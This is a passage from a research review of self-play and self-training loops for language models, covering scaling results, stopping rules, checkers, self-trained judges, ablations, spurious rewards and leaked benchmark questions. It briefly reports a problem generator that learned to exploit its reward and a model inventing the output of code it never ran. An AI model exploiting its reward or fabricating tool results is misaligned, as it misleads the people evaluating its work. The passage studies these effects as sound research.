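Training also penalises the generator for departing from a uniform distribution over programs, in which each extra token makes a program 19 times less likely. This penalty favours short programs.

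### Predicting data it has never seen

Cowsik and colleagues trained models of up to 24.4 million parameters on as many as 34.36 billion tokens of this output. They then tested the learner on data it had not trained on: text, images, speech, melodies, DNA, code and formal proofs, all converted to bytes. The loss is the average number of bits per byte, and a model that assigns equal probability to all 256 byte values scores 8.

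On every kind of data, the loss fell predictably as computation $C$ increased. Cowsik and colleagues fitted the curve $L(C)=E+AC^{-\alpha}$, where $E$ is the floor the loss approaches. For web text, $\alpha$ was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the gap between the loss and $E$. Published exponents for models trained on real text are lower, ranging from 0.048 to 0.099. The self-play exponents were also higher than the published ones for 8-bit audio, but lower for C code and formal proofs.

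A similar exponent doesn't mean similar performance, because the exponent describes only how fast the loss approaches its floor. The floor is much higher for a model that has never been trained on English. In experiments with 1-million-parameter models, the loss on web text was 5.34 bits per byte, while a predictor using only English character frequencies would need between 4 and 5. Some of the improvement on other data is also basic. The DNA file uses only eight symbols, so learning which symbols occur cuts the loss from 8 bits per byte to 3 before the model learns anything else about DNA.

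Results from the same small models show how much the learned generator contributes. The table gives the loss for self-play, for programs made of random tokens, and for self-play with the rewards shuffled among the programs in each round.

| Test data | Self-play | Random programs | Self-play with shuffled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 | 5.96 |
| C code | 4.16 | 7.92 | 4.79 |
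| Images | 5.96 | 7.83 | 7.14 |
| Audio, 8-bit | 2.27 | 3.93 | 2.91 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 | 3.26 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 | 2.50 |

Random programs are written in the same language, so being able to express any computation is not enough, and the loop has to find the useful programs. Cowsik and colleagues are right that the last column is evidence that the reward must go to the right programs, but shuffling the rewards keeps about three-quarters of the improvement over random programs on web text, and more than that on C code and melodies. Much of the benefit must come from other parts of the loop, perhaps from training the generator on its own replayed and altered programs.

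Cowsik and colleagues also trained models on strings from random grammars, an idea from linguistics in which fixed rules combine a few symbols into nested phrases. On text and code, which also have nested phrases, these models did better than models trained on 34 billion tokens of self-play. The self-play models did substantially better on images, music, audio and speech, where the idea from linguistics didn't apply.

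Besides predicting real data, the learner could pick up some tasks from examples. Cowsik and colleagues gave it several worked examples and asked it to complete the next one, with no further training. In one task the rule was to add two bytes, wrapping around at 256, so that 200 and 100 give 44. After about four examples the learner got the lower four binary digits of the sum right, and by eight it got the upper four right too. Its accuracy was close to 100 percent on reversing a string and on recalling pairs from a list. Models trained on random grammars did well only on recalling pairs, and those trained on random programs showed little sign of learning from the examples.

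The generator improved too. Cowsik and colleagues built fixed sets of programs from successive stages of its training and trained a new small learner on each set. Sets that drew on later stages had higher epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues' measure of learnable structure, and learners trained on them made better predictions on real text, audio and images.

Some of the generator's programs printed familiar mathematical sequences. The table compares when each sequence first appeared with the average number of rounds random drawing would need to find it, also at 1,024 new programs per round.

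| Sequence (wrapping at 256) | Round found by self-play | Expected round for random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0 | About 105 |
| Geometric, such as 1, 3, 9, 27 | 256 | More than 53,000 |
| Fibonacci, such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 512 | More than 53,000 |
| Quadratic | 512 | More than 53,000 |
| Cubic | 512 | More than 53,000 |

The figure of 53,000 is a statistical lower bound. Cowsik and colleagues drew 164 million random programs and found 1,526 arithmetic sequences but none of the other four kinds. The self-play column lists the earliest sighting in any of the scaling runs, which makes self-play look slightly better, but the researchers saved programs only every 256 rounds, so the true first appearances may have been earlier. They haven't shown that these sequences are the reason the learner predicts real data better, and they suggest testing this by removing the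 sequences from training.

### What people still supplied

Without a pretrained prior, the remaining external inputs are easier to see. The largest is probably the programming language. Cowsik and colleagues added ten shorthand tokens to its eight instructions because preliminary experiments suggested that self-play worked better with them. Each shorthand token stands for a combination of instructions that human programmers often use. An end-of-program token brings the total to 19.

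The shorthand makes some sequences much easier to find. The token `L` empties a cell and adds three times its value to the next one, so the six-token program `+[.L>]` prints 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on. A program made of random tokens starts this way about once in 47 million tries, and whatever comes after doesn't matter because the loop never ends. Written without shorthand, the same opening takes 13 instructions, and random choice among the eight instructions and the end token would produce it about once in 2.5 trillion tries. The designers' choice of `L` therefore made this program about 54,000 times easier to hit on. (By the same arithmetic, 164 million random draws should have contained three or four programs that start this way, so the bound for geometric sequences may be slightly too high. Self-play's lead over random drawing would still be enormous.)

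The shorthand helps explain how soon both self-play and the random baseline could find anything, but it can't explain why self-play beat the baseline, because both used the same 19 tokens.

Cowsik and colleagues chose the reward after trying several at a small scale. They also had to tune the learning rates, the batch size and the strength of the pull towards the uniform distribution. They picked the settings that gave the lowest average loss on samples of web text and DNA, because the learner's loss on its own training data also depends on how hard the generator's programs are and so can't be used to compare settings. They describe this as "limited leakage".

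The leak from tuning is small. Picking one of 1,000 combinations of settings, for instance, passes on at most 10 bits, and real data never changed the weights directly. Each run is closed by Schaul's definition, but the tuning before it was not, so the results on text and DNA are not quite as free of external signal as those on images, audio and melodies.

### Contingent information and universal structure

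To explain how a model that has seen no English can get better at predicting it, Cowsik and colleagues split what a model learns from data into two parts. Contingent information, such as facts and symbols, is specific to the world or dataset the data came from. Universal structure consists of patterns found in many kinds of data, such as copying, recursion and phrases inside phrases. Suppose a story mentions someone called Zuzana twice. Predicting the name the first time takes knowledge of Czech or Slovak names, but the second time, a model that has learned to copy can fill in "ana" after "Zuz".

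They add the split to a standard formula for how the loss depends on a model's size $N$ and its data:

$$L=E+a\,N^{-\alpha}+b\,D_c^{-\beta}+c\,D_u^{-\gamma}.$$

$D_c$ is the amount of contingent information available and $D_u$ the amount of universal structure. Self-play does not change $D_c$, so the third term becomes part of the floor. If the loop produces universal structure at a steady power-law rate, the last term shrinks as it does in the experiments. Ordinary training on real data increases both $D_c$ and $D_u$. Self-play increases only $D_u$ but has similar exponents, so Cowsik and colleagues cautiously suggest that universal structure may account for an important part of what models gain from more real data.

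The formula fits the results but is hard to test, because nobody has measured $D_c$ or $D_u$ separately, and other explanations would also produce a curve that falls towards a floor. Taken literally, the formula also gives an infinite third term in this experiment, because Cowsik and colleagues say that $D_c$ is zero during self-play. At test time, however, the learner gets some contingent information from the earlier bytes of the passage it is predicting, and perhaps $D_c$ should be that amount.

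The distinction doesn't depend on the formula. Cowsik and colleagues write that facts about a particular world "must ultimately enter through interaction with that world", which the data processing inequality also implies. Tel Aviv University, where some of them work, made the same point when it announced the study, according to Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026).

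Self-play can reduce the amount of real data a model needs later. After self-play, Cowsik and colleagues trained their 24.4-million-parameter learner on real data, alongside an identical model that started from random weights. On small colour images, the self-play model converged after 421 million tokens and the other after 588 million. On recordings of everyday sounds, they converged after 320 million and 496 million. The self-play model also learned faster on web text. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) lists similar results for models that trained first on cellular automata or formal languages.

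By the end of training, most of the difference in loss had disappeared, so the head start mainly saved real data. Saving some 170 million real tokens took about 34 billion artificial ones. Cowsik and colleagues leave the artificial tokens out of the comparison because one self-play model can serve as the starting point for many others.

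## Experiments that add or remove one input

Starting from random weights removes the whole pretrained prior. Other researchers keep the prior, change something smaller, such as the checker, the documents, the judge or the round at which training stops, and compare the result with an otherwise similar run.

### Who decides when to stop

An early experiment of this kind tested self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer without any change to its weights. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that earlier gains from self-correction had depended on using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

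Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. It then revises all its answers, fixing 8 wrong ones and spoiling 10 right ones, so its score falls to 68. If the experimenter uses an answer key to stop the model from revising answers that are already right, it keeps those 10 and scores 78. For a new question, there is no answer key to use. As Han and colleagues summarise the finding, self-correction without outside feedback often fails to improve reasoning and can make it worse.

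Training raises the same problem on a larger scale, because someone has to choose which round to stop at. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites several later studies in which more self-training did harm. Wu and colleagues (2024) found that models could get better at answering on the first try while their answers grew less varied and they generalised less well. Lin (2026) saw accuracy on coding tasks rise and then collapse, and recovered part of the loss by stopping early.

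### Fifteen rounds with nothing added

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* also tests whether a loop can determine its own stopping point. The stopping rule uses a measure called learnable information gain, which reached zero one round before accuracy peaked in the 15-round run on Qwen3-4B-Base.

To calculate it for round $t$, the researchers take a fresh copy of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, and train it for one pass on the questions and answers from round $t-1$. They then compare how well it predicts the two rounds:

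$$C_t=\bar\ell(D_t)-\bar\ell(D_{t-1}).$$

Here $\bar\ell(D)$ is the small model's average loss per token on the data $D$. If the loss is 0.90 on the old round and 1.05 on the new one, the gain is 0.15. If the small model fitted the old round perfectly, and leaving aside differences in length, the gain would be

$$C_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1})+\big[H(p_t)-H(p_{t-1})\big],$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution of the text in round $t$. The $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term is the extra cost of predicting the new text with the old round's probabilities, and the bracket is the change in entropy, or variety.

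These two terms can cancel out. Suppose half the questions in the old round are algebra and half are geometry, so naming a question's type takes one bit. In the new round, 90 percent are algebra. Naming either type still takes one bit under the old probabilities, so the gain is zero. The distribution has moved by 0.53 bits, but its entropy has fallen by the same amount. The opposite change, from 90 percent algebra to half, gives a gain of 1.27 bits. A gain of zero can therefore mean that nothing has changed or that the questions have become narrower. The measure also doesn't detect errors, so a round that switched to random digits would score highly.

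The stopping rule ends training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. The researchers tested it on six loops, all starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. In the table, SPIN trains a model to tell human answers from its own, and R-Diverse is a proposer–solver loop designed to keep its questions varied. Each entry is accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, with the chosen round in brackets.

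| Loop | Round 15 | Stopped using held-out answers | Stopped using information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare loop | 28.9 | 43.0 (4) | 43.0 (4) |
| STaR | 36.4 | 45.2 (8) | 44.9 (6) |
| SPIN | 37.4 | 47.6 (7) | 46.6 (6) |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | 41.6 | 48.1 (8) | 47.2 (7) |
| R-Zero | 44.3 | 48.6 (10) | 47.9 (8) |
| R-Diverse | 45.5 | 49.6 (9) | 48.4 (7) |
| Average | 39.0 | 47.0 | 46.3 |

Stopping using held-out answers raises the average by 8.0 points over running to round 15, and the rule that needs no answers raises it by 7.3. So in training, unlike in the self-correction experiments, the model's own text provides most of the benefit of an answer key. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of both methods, since few developers would run the loop to round 15 while performance declined and then keep the last version.

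The run that peaked at round 4 is the bare loop in the top row, and the paper describes it inconsistently. The main text calls it R-Zero, but the table lists R-Zero separately, with a much later peak. According to an appendix, the bare loop checked its answers against the true ones, whereas R-Zero uses a majority vote. If the appendix is right, the bare loop had a reliable outside signal and still lost 14 points. Absolute Zero Reasoner also declined after its peak, even though an interpreter checked every answer.

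At five points in the bare loop's training, the researchers sampled eight solutions from the model for each of 500 held-out problems. At the peak, at least one of the eight was correct for 75.4 percent of the problems, and the model found an average of 2.6 different correct routes per problem. By round 15, these figures had fallen to 55.6 percent and 1.4.

Sampling can cause this kind of narrowing by itself. The loop samples at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely choices more likely. If a model takes the rarer of two correct routes 20 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, it takes that route only 12 percent of the time at 0.7. A model that learned to copy those samples exactly would then take the rarer route about 6 percent of the time when sampled at 0.7. After one more round the route would disappear, because the sampler also drops choices outside the most likely 95 percent. The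 paper argues that reinforcement learning on highly rewarded answers has a similar effect, though it isn't simple copying.

The fall occurred in more than one model and subject. Llama-3.1-8B peaked at round 5 on MATH, then fell from 45.2 to 37.8 percent. Qwen3-4B peaked at round 6 on a set of coding problems, then fell from 59.1 to 51.7 percent. In both cases, the information gain dropped below the threshold one round before the peak.

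### Adding questions and human examples

The researchers also tried adding outside material once the loop had stalled. In this optional external phase, they used only the questions from public collections of mathematics problems. The model still wrote the solutions, and its most frequent answer still served as the label.

To choose the questions, they train two small models, one on solutions that matched the majority answer in the last round and one on solutions that didn't. They add a new item if it differs from the last round's text and the second model predicts it better than the first, which suggests that it resembles the problems the main model gets wrong. ("Wrong" here means that a solution disagreed with the vote.)

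Qwen3-4B-Base started with an average score of 42.6 on seven mathematics benchmarks. The loop raised the average to 50.2 without the stopping rule, 52.5 with it, and 53.6 when the researchers also gave more weight to unfamiliar samples. The external phase then raised it to 55.7. This 2.1-point gain is larger than the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.4 points or less, but it combines the effects of new questions and further training.

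People can add a few worked examples instead. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Few, a loop in which human examples guide the proposer's new questions and a curriculum chooses what the solver practises. R-Few uses 1 to 5 percent human data, and in mathematics and general reasoning it comes close to or beats systems trained on much larger labelled datasets. According to the paper, the examples keep the loop from drifting.

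That comparison shows that a small amount of human data can replace a large amount. Running the same loop without the examples, but with the same curriculum, would show what the examples themselves add. Their effect probably depends on how the loop uses them. An example shown to the proposer mostly illustrates what a good question looks like and can affect thousands of generated tasks, whereas an example used as a training label corrects one answer.

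### Adding documents

In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the software picks a passage from a collection of 20,000 web documents, and the model, acting as proposer, writes a question whose answer is in the passage. The same model then tries to answer the question without seeing the passage. A rule-based check compares its answer with the one taken from the document.

The proposer's reward is highest, at 1, when four of the solver's eight attempts succeed. It is about 0.37 for one success and about 0.04 for none, and an invalid question gets −0.1. The software drew about 82,000 passages over 640 training steps, so it used each document about four times on average.

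The table gives the average score over mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before | After SPICE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 44.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 48.7 | 5.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 25.2 | 10.5 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 32.4 | 11.9 |

For all four models, SPICE scored higher than Absolute Zero Reasoner and R-Zero, which writes questions without documents. Liu, Jin and colleagues ran both of these methods themselves, with the same evaluation. SPICE also beat a version in which a fixed, much larger model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, wrote the questions.

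Besides documents, R-Zero differs from SPICE in using majority votes as labels and training the proposer and solver as separate copies, so removing the documents from SPICE itself is a cleaner test. When Liu, Jin and colleagues did this, the model improved only a little and the proposer stopped producing suitably hard questions. With documents, both roles kept improving. The step-200 solver's success rate fell from 55 to 35 percent on questions from later proposers. On the step-200 proposer's questions, later solvers raised the success rate from 55 to 85 percent.

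Documents supply answers that the model did not make up, vary the topics, and let the proposer know something that the solver may not. Liu, Jin and colleagues blame the failure of ungrounded loops on the lack of outside answers and of this difference in knowledge. The documents may also contain facts that are new to the model, but the experiment can't show that they do. They come from the public web, as does most pretraining text, so the model may have seen many of them before. Any it has seen are external to its current weights but not to its pretraining data, like the frozen copy of a model that restores forgotten facts.

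Liu and colleagues, who measure self-play by learnable information, doubt that a fixed collection of documents can sustain a self-play loop for long. They argue that training on it eventually amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the same texts, and that the proposer should look for new documents that suit the solver's current weaknesses. Four passes through 20,000 documents are too few to show whether they are right.

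### Adding a checker

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* compares a closed loop with a checked one in a simulation. In each of 48 trials, a hidden rule from a list of 11,250 generates a string of binary digits. The list includes rules that repeat a fixed block and rules that combine earlier digits. The learner has the list, sees the first eight digits, and picks a rule that fits them. It then adds one digit to its evidence in each of 14 cycles.

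The three loops differ only in the source of the added digit. In the closed loop, the learner predicts the digit with its chosen rule and accepts the prediction as evidence. In the other two, the learner gets the true digit, in one at a random position and in the other at the position where the most likely rules disagree most.

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on 64 later digits | Hidden rule found | Average cycles to find it |
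|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's own prediction | 0.538 | 1 of 48 | 14.7 |
| True digit, random position | 0.990 | 42 of 48 | 7.3 |
| True digit, most uncertain position | 1.000 | 48 of 48 | 5.0 |

(A trial in which the learner never found the rule counts as 15 cycles.)

The closed loop did little better than chance. Suppose the first eight digits are 01100110 and the learner guesses that the block 0110 repeats. It predicts 0 for the ninth digit and adds that prediction to its evidence, so it now has nine digits that agree with the guess. All three loops agreed perfectly with their own evidence throughout, so checking only for consistency would not have revealed a problem.

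A rough count of bits explains the speed of the best loop. If eight digits split the 11,250 rules evenly, about 44 rules would still fit. Each further well-chosen digit can halve that number, so five or six more should be enough. The learner needed 5.0 on average.

This experiment is far from language model training. It involves no language model, the right answer is always on the learner's list, and the checker never makes a mistake. Besides accepting or rejecting answers, the checker reveals a fact about a hidden rule that the learner could not discover any other way. By the data processing inequality, the closed loop could succeed only by luck. By contrast, a code interpreter mostly works out the consequences of rules that a coding model has already encountered.

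A companion experiment gave the learner only 16 true digits and varied only the maximum length of the rules it could consider. At the largest maximum, averaging over all the rules that fit those digits predicted 74.8 percent of the next 64 digits correctly. A small transformer trained on the same 16 digits predicted 54.4 percent correctly. Computation therefore helped without new evidence, but it relied on a list of rules that Zenil and colleagues had written in advance and that always included the right one.

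Comparisons between real loops are harder to interpret, because changing the checker usually means changing the tasks as well. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* retrained Absolute Zero Reasoner and R-Zero from Qwen3-4B-Base under the same conditions. Absolute Zero Reasoner, which uses an exact interpreter, averaged 46.5 on the seven mathematics benchmarks, and R-Zero, which uses majority votes, averaged 48.9. This doesn't show that votes are better than an interpreter, because R-Zero practises mathematics and Absolute Zero Reasoner practises code.

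### A judge trained on its own verdicts

Many tasks have no exact checker, so developers use a model as the judge. In ongoing work, Li and colleagues describe a judge that decided whether responses met a user's requirements, such as being concise or following a certain format. In one variant, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation, and each version trained on the previous version's verdicts. Li and colleagues give no figures, but they report that the judge accepted fewer of the same responses at each iteration and eventually rejected almost all of them.

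A small bias can produce this result if it compounds. If a judge starts by accepting 60 percent of responses and each new version accepts four-fifths as many as the last, it accepts only about 6 percent after ten iterations. Li and colleagues note that their judge's criticisms seemed reasonable at each iteration. A judge that rejects nearly everything also provides poor training signal, because its verdicts are predictable.

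The theorem only partly explains the collapse, which Li and colleagues treat as an example of it. The data processing inequality implies that the judge cannot learn more about good responses from its own verdicts. It doesn't imply that the judge must become stricter, and a judge could equally well drift towards accepting everything. The judge in the experiment also both lacked written requirements and trained on its own output, and either condition might have mattered more.

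Other judges have held up better, including Li and colleagues' fixed judge with written rubrics and J-Zero's Judge, which trains alongside the other models on assumed rankings. Liu and colleagues mention two other systems that periodically use correct answers to recalibrate a judge that is still learning.

These results suggest that a judge needs something to keep its standards stable, such as a written rubric, an assumed ranking or an occasional correct answer. But they come from different systems and tasks, so they are weaker evidence than a single experiment comparing a frozen judge, a judge trained with one of these and a judge trained with none of them.

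### Changing the prompts, tasks and proposer

Absolute Zero reports experiments on Qwen2.5 7B that removed parts of the Absolute Zero Reasoner design one at a time. Every version kept the interpreter.

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| Deduction and abduction, no induction | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
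| No earlier programs in the proposer's prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| Proposer not trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

The full system gained 7.0 points, and removing induction tasks reduced the gain to 4.0. People chose the three task types, so this part of the gain depended on a human decision, though a few words are enough to state it.

Removing the earlier programs from the proposer's prompt also lowered the score by 3.0 points. The model had written those programs itself, so they were not external signal under any of the published definitions. They are included to keep new programs different from old ones, so losing that variety lowered the score here as much as removing a whole task type.

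Training the proposer mattered less. When the developers only prompted the proposer, the system still achieved 80 percent of its gain. The developers suggest that training one model for both roles may cause the roles to interfere with each other.

Removing induction or the earlier programs lowered the score by 3.0 points each, and removing the proposer's training lowered it by 1.4. These drops add up to 7.4 points, more than the total gain, so the effects overlap. The developers tested only one starting model, and the half-point difference between the two versions with fewer task types is too small to mean much.

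Liu and colleagues used the same three task types to examine the data that a loop produces. In one experiment, they had different models write tasks, trained solvers of different sizes on those tasks, and estimated the epiplexity of each dataset. Stronger proposers generally wrote data with more learnable structure, and induction tasks had the most. The estimate rose and then fell as solver size increased. They think it fell because the largest solvers memorised the data instead of learning its patterns.

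They also trained Qwen2.5-3B for nine iterations of self-play. The solver's reward rose in all three task types, most in abduction, where it went from 0.15 to 0.94. The epiplexity of the data did not rise with it. For induction tasks, it was about 76,000 bits in five iterations and about 460,000 in the other four, with no trend across iterations.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward is a poor guide to whether a loop is still producing anything to learn. The rewards support this conclusion, since a solver that succeeds at almost every abduction task is probably getting easy ones. The proposer's reward for those tasks fell from −0.15 to −0.46. But the jumps between two levels look more like an artifact of the estimate than a change in the data. The method trains a model for several passes and reports the value from the pass with the shortest total description, so a slight change in the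 data could change which pass is chosen.

### Why a loop stops improving

When adding an input gets a stalled loop moving again, the loop may have run out of information, but the experiments are consistent with at least three other explanations.

Lost diversity is the explanation with the most support. The bare loop found fewer correct routes as it declined, although it apparently had true answers to check against. R-Diverse averaged 52.6 on the seven mathematics benchmarks, 3.6 points more than R-Zero, without any outside questions. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* also cites Pu and colleagues (2026), who found that a loop's stability depends more on which generated tasks enter training than on reward design. A document or an outside question may therefore help by prompting the model to use knowledge it has but has stopped using.

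Inaccurate labels can also stall a loop, and R-Zero's labels became less accurate with each iteration. Label errors can't be the whole explanation, because Absolute Zero Reasoner also declined, and it checks answers with an interpreter that doesn't make such errors. An exact check guarantees that the answer to a task is right, but the task may still be trivial. Bailey and colleagues (2026), whom the same paper cites, traced the plateau in long self-play runs to a different cause, a problem generator that had learned to exploit its reward.

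Liu and colleagues stress limited capacity as the explanation for why a loop stalls. A model of fixed size that can write only a limited amount of reasoning may be unable to use the harder tasks that the loop produces, so those tasks are effectively noise to it. In one case, the external phase is evidence against this explanation, because a model of the same size kept improving when it received new questions. A fair test would give a stalled loop a larger model or more room to reason, and change nothing else.

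Removing an input can show that a gain depends on it, but not whether the input supplied facts, selected among answers the model could already give, or kept the tasks varied. If removing it makes no difference, another input may have taken its place.

Researchers could separate these effects by varying the documents used in training. They could train one loop on texts written after the model's pretraining ended, a second on older texts from its pretraining data, and a third on texts the model wrote itself, with the same number of questions in each. They could then test all three on facts that appear only in the recent texts, and on reasoning problems that don't require those facts. If only the first loop improved on the facts but all three improved equally on the reasoning problems, the recent texts would have supplied new facts, and the gain in reasoning would have come from practice.

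## Gains from uninformative rewards and leaked test questions

Experimenters can remove the information from an input without removing the input itself. For a reward, the training software can give each response a 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of its content, while everything else in the training stays the same. If scores rise as much as they did with the real reward, the rise can't have come from information in the reward about which answers were right.

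Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove this formally. Let $R$ be the coin-toss reward, $C$ whether the response is correct, $X$ the question and $H$ everything that happened earlier in training. Then

$$I(R;C\mid H,X)=0.$$

Two training runs with the same random draws but different answer keys would end with the same weights. Training never uses the key, so both runs would produce the same responses, rewards and updates. This argument fails if someone uses the real answers to choose the stopping round or the best run.

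### Five rewards for one model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this control on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. They trained it with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each attempt against the average of its group, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before training, it scored 49.4 percent.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain in points |
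|---|---|---|
| True | its answer matches the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the most common of 64 answers from the starting model | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | its answer matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Only the random reward carries no information at all. For the incorrect reward, the researchers needed the true answers to identify wrong majority answers. They suspect that many of these were nearly right, and that rewarding them therefore still favoured mostly sound reasoning. Random rewards given with probabilities from 0.001 to 0.7 all led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. A probability of zero changed nothing, because every response's reward then equals its group's average.

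The effect was smaller on other tests and models. On the 2024 AIME, the random reward added 10.2 points and the true one 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than any of the models' training data, the true reward clearly did best, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the random, incorrect and format rewards, and the OLMo models made significant gains only with the true reward.

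### Habits the model already had

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to habits from pretraining that the later training made more frequent. One habit they studied closely is writing Python code in the middle of a solution, without an interpreter to run it. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a short program, made up its output (10.816653826391969, which is correct) and answered $3\sqrt{13}$.

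Before training, 65 percent of the model's solutions contained code. It got 60.9 percent of those right, against 28.0 percent of the rest. After training with the random reward, the share with code rose to 95.6 percent. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised the score to about 59 percent, which accounts for roughly 10 of the 21.4 points gained.

An intervention without training supports this explanation. When the researchers forced every solution to open with "Let's solve this using Python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose by 15.0 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which never wrote code on its own, fell by 21.6. But code doesn't explain all the gains. When only solutions without Python could earn a reward, the gains from the format reward disappeared, but the incorrect reward still worked just as well on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues suggest that training also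 encouraged other useful habits, such as not repeating text.

Random rewards push code up as often as down on average, so it is less clear why they would favour any habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a limit on how far GRPO can change a token's probability on one batch of responses. With the usual settings, the algorithm stops pushing a rewarded token up once it is 1.2 times as likely as it was at the start of the batch, and stops pushing a penalised token down at 0.8 times. Past either limit, the only pushes left are those back towards the starting probability.

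Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, illustrate the effect of clipping with two tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either, so the effects roughly cancel. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push it back up. Random rewards would therefore strengthen whatever the model already does most often.

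### Replies about the algorithm

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that GRPO with random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one random seed and made it worse with another. With RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the expected gradient more faithfully, performance stayed flat under random rewards and improved only with true ones. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted towards the one that was more likely at the start. These results support the idea that GRPO itself is biased, but they make the 21.4-point gain look less dependable.

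Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. They found that it affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In their runs, turning clipping off often improved the model, and leaving it on could lower scores. Shao and colleagues had found no robust gain without clipping, though their results without it varied a lot. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* still presents clipping as the explanation, so the mechanism remains in dispute.

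Chen and colleagues also saw gains in a Llama model that had been trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, before training became unstable. This shows the effect isn't confined to Qwen, but leaked questions could still explain the gain, because Chen and colleagues say the model's base and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500.

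They argue that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. In a group of $G$ attempts with $n$ correct, the true reward would give the correct attempts a total push of $n(G-n)/G$ before rescaling, which is 4 when 8 of 16 attempts are correct and about 0.9 when 15 are. With a random reward, this whole push is lost on average, so correct attempts get no net push on average, however strong the model is. The formula explains why strong models have less to lose, but not why their scores go up.

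### Completing questions from a fragment

Wu and colleagues proposed instead that Qwen had seen the test questions in pretraining. To check, they had models continue each question from its first 60 percent, and also from shorter and longer fragments. The first 40 percent of one question was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". From this, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question, about $2^{24}$ being a perfect $n$th power, word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors.

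The table gives the percentage of questions whose remaining text the model reproduced exactly from the first 60 percent.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.8 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
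| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The drop to zero on the newer questions is strong evidence that the older ones were in Qwen's pretraining data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 percent of MATH-500 questions from fragments, against 2.4 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. This comparison is weaker evidence because Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered only 1.6 percent of the complete questions in the same setting. Llama's instruction-tuned version correctly answered 15.0 percent from fragments, so a correct answer alone doesn't prove a leak.

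The test can also miss leaks. Qwen3-4B, the chat version of Qwen3-4B-Base, completed only 5.2 percent of the MATH-500 questions. Further training may make a model less likely to recite a question but leave its information about the answer intact.

Next, Wu and colleagues built a test that could not have leaked. Their program, RandomCalculation, generates arithmetic expressions with a chosen number of steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others. The model improved steadily with a true reward, which gave partial credit for close answers. Random rewards made training unstable and produced marginal gains on five-step problems, which mostly disappeared on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

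Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked questions, rather than strong mathematical ability, explain the gains from random rewards. However, RandomCalculation is newer than MATH-500 and also tests a different skill, long decimal arithmetic, for which Qwen's other habits may be less useful.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of leaked test questions inside the model. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with incorrect rewards, it assigned higher probability to the answers on MATH-500 but became worse at predicting the question and answer text as a whole. Llama and OLMo became worse at predicting both the answers and the full text. By scaling the activity of certain units in Qwen's network, they could raise or lower its scores on the benchmarks they considered leaked.

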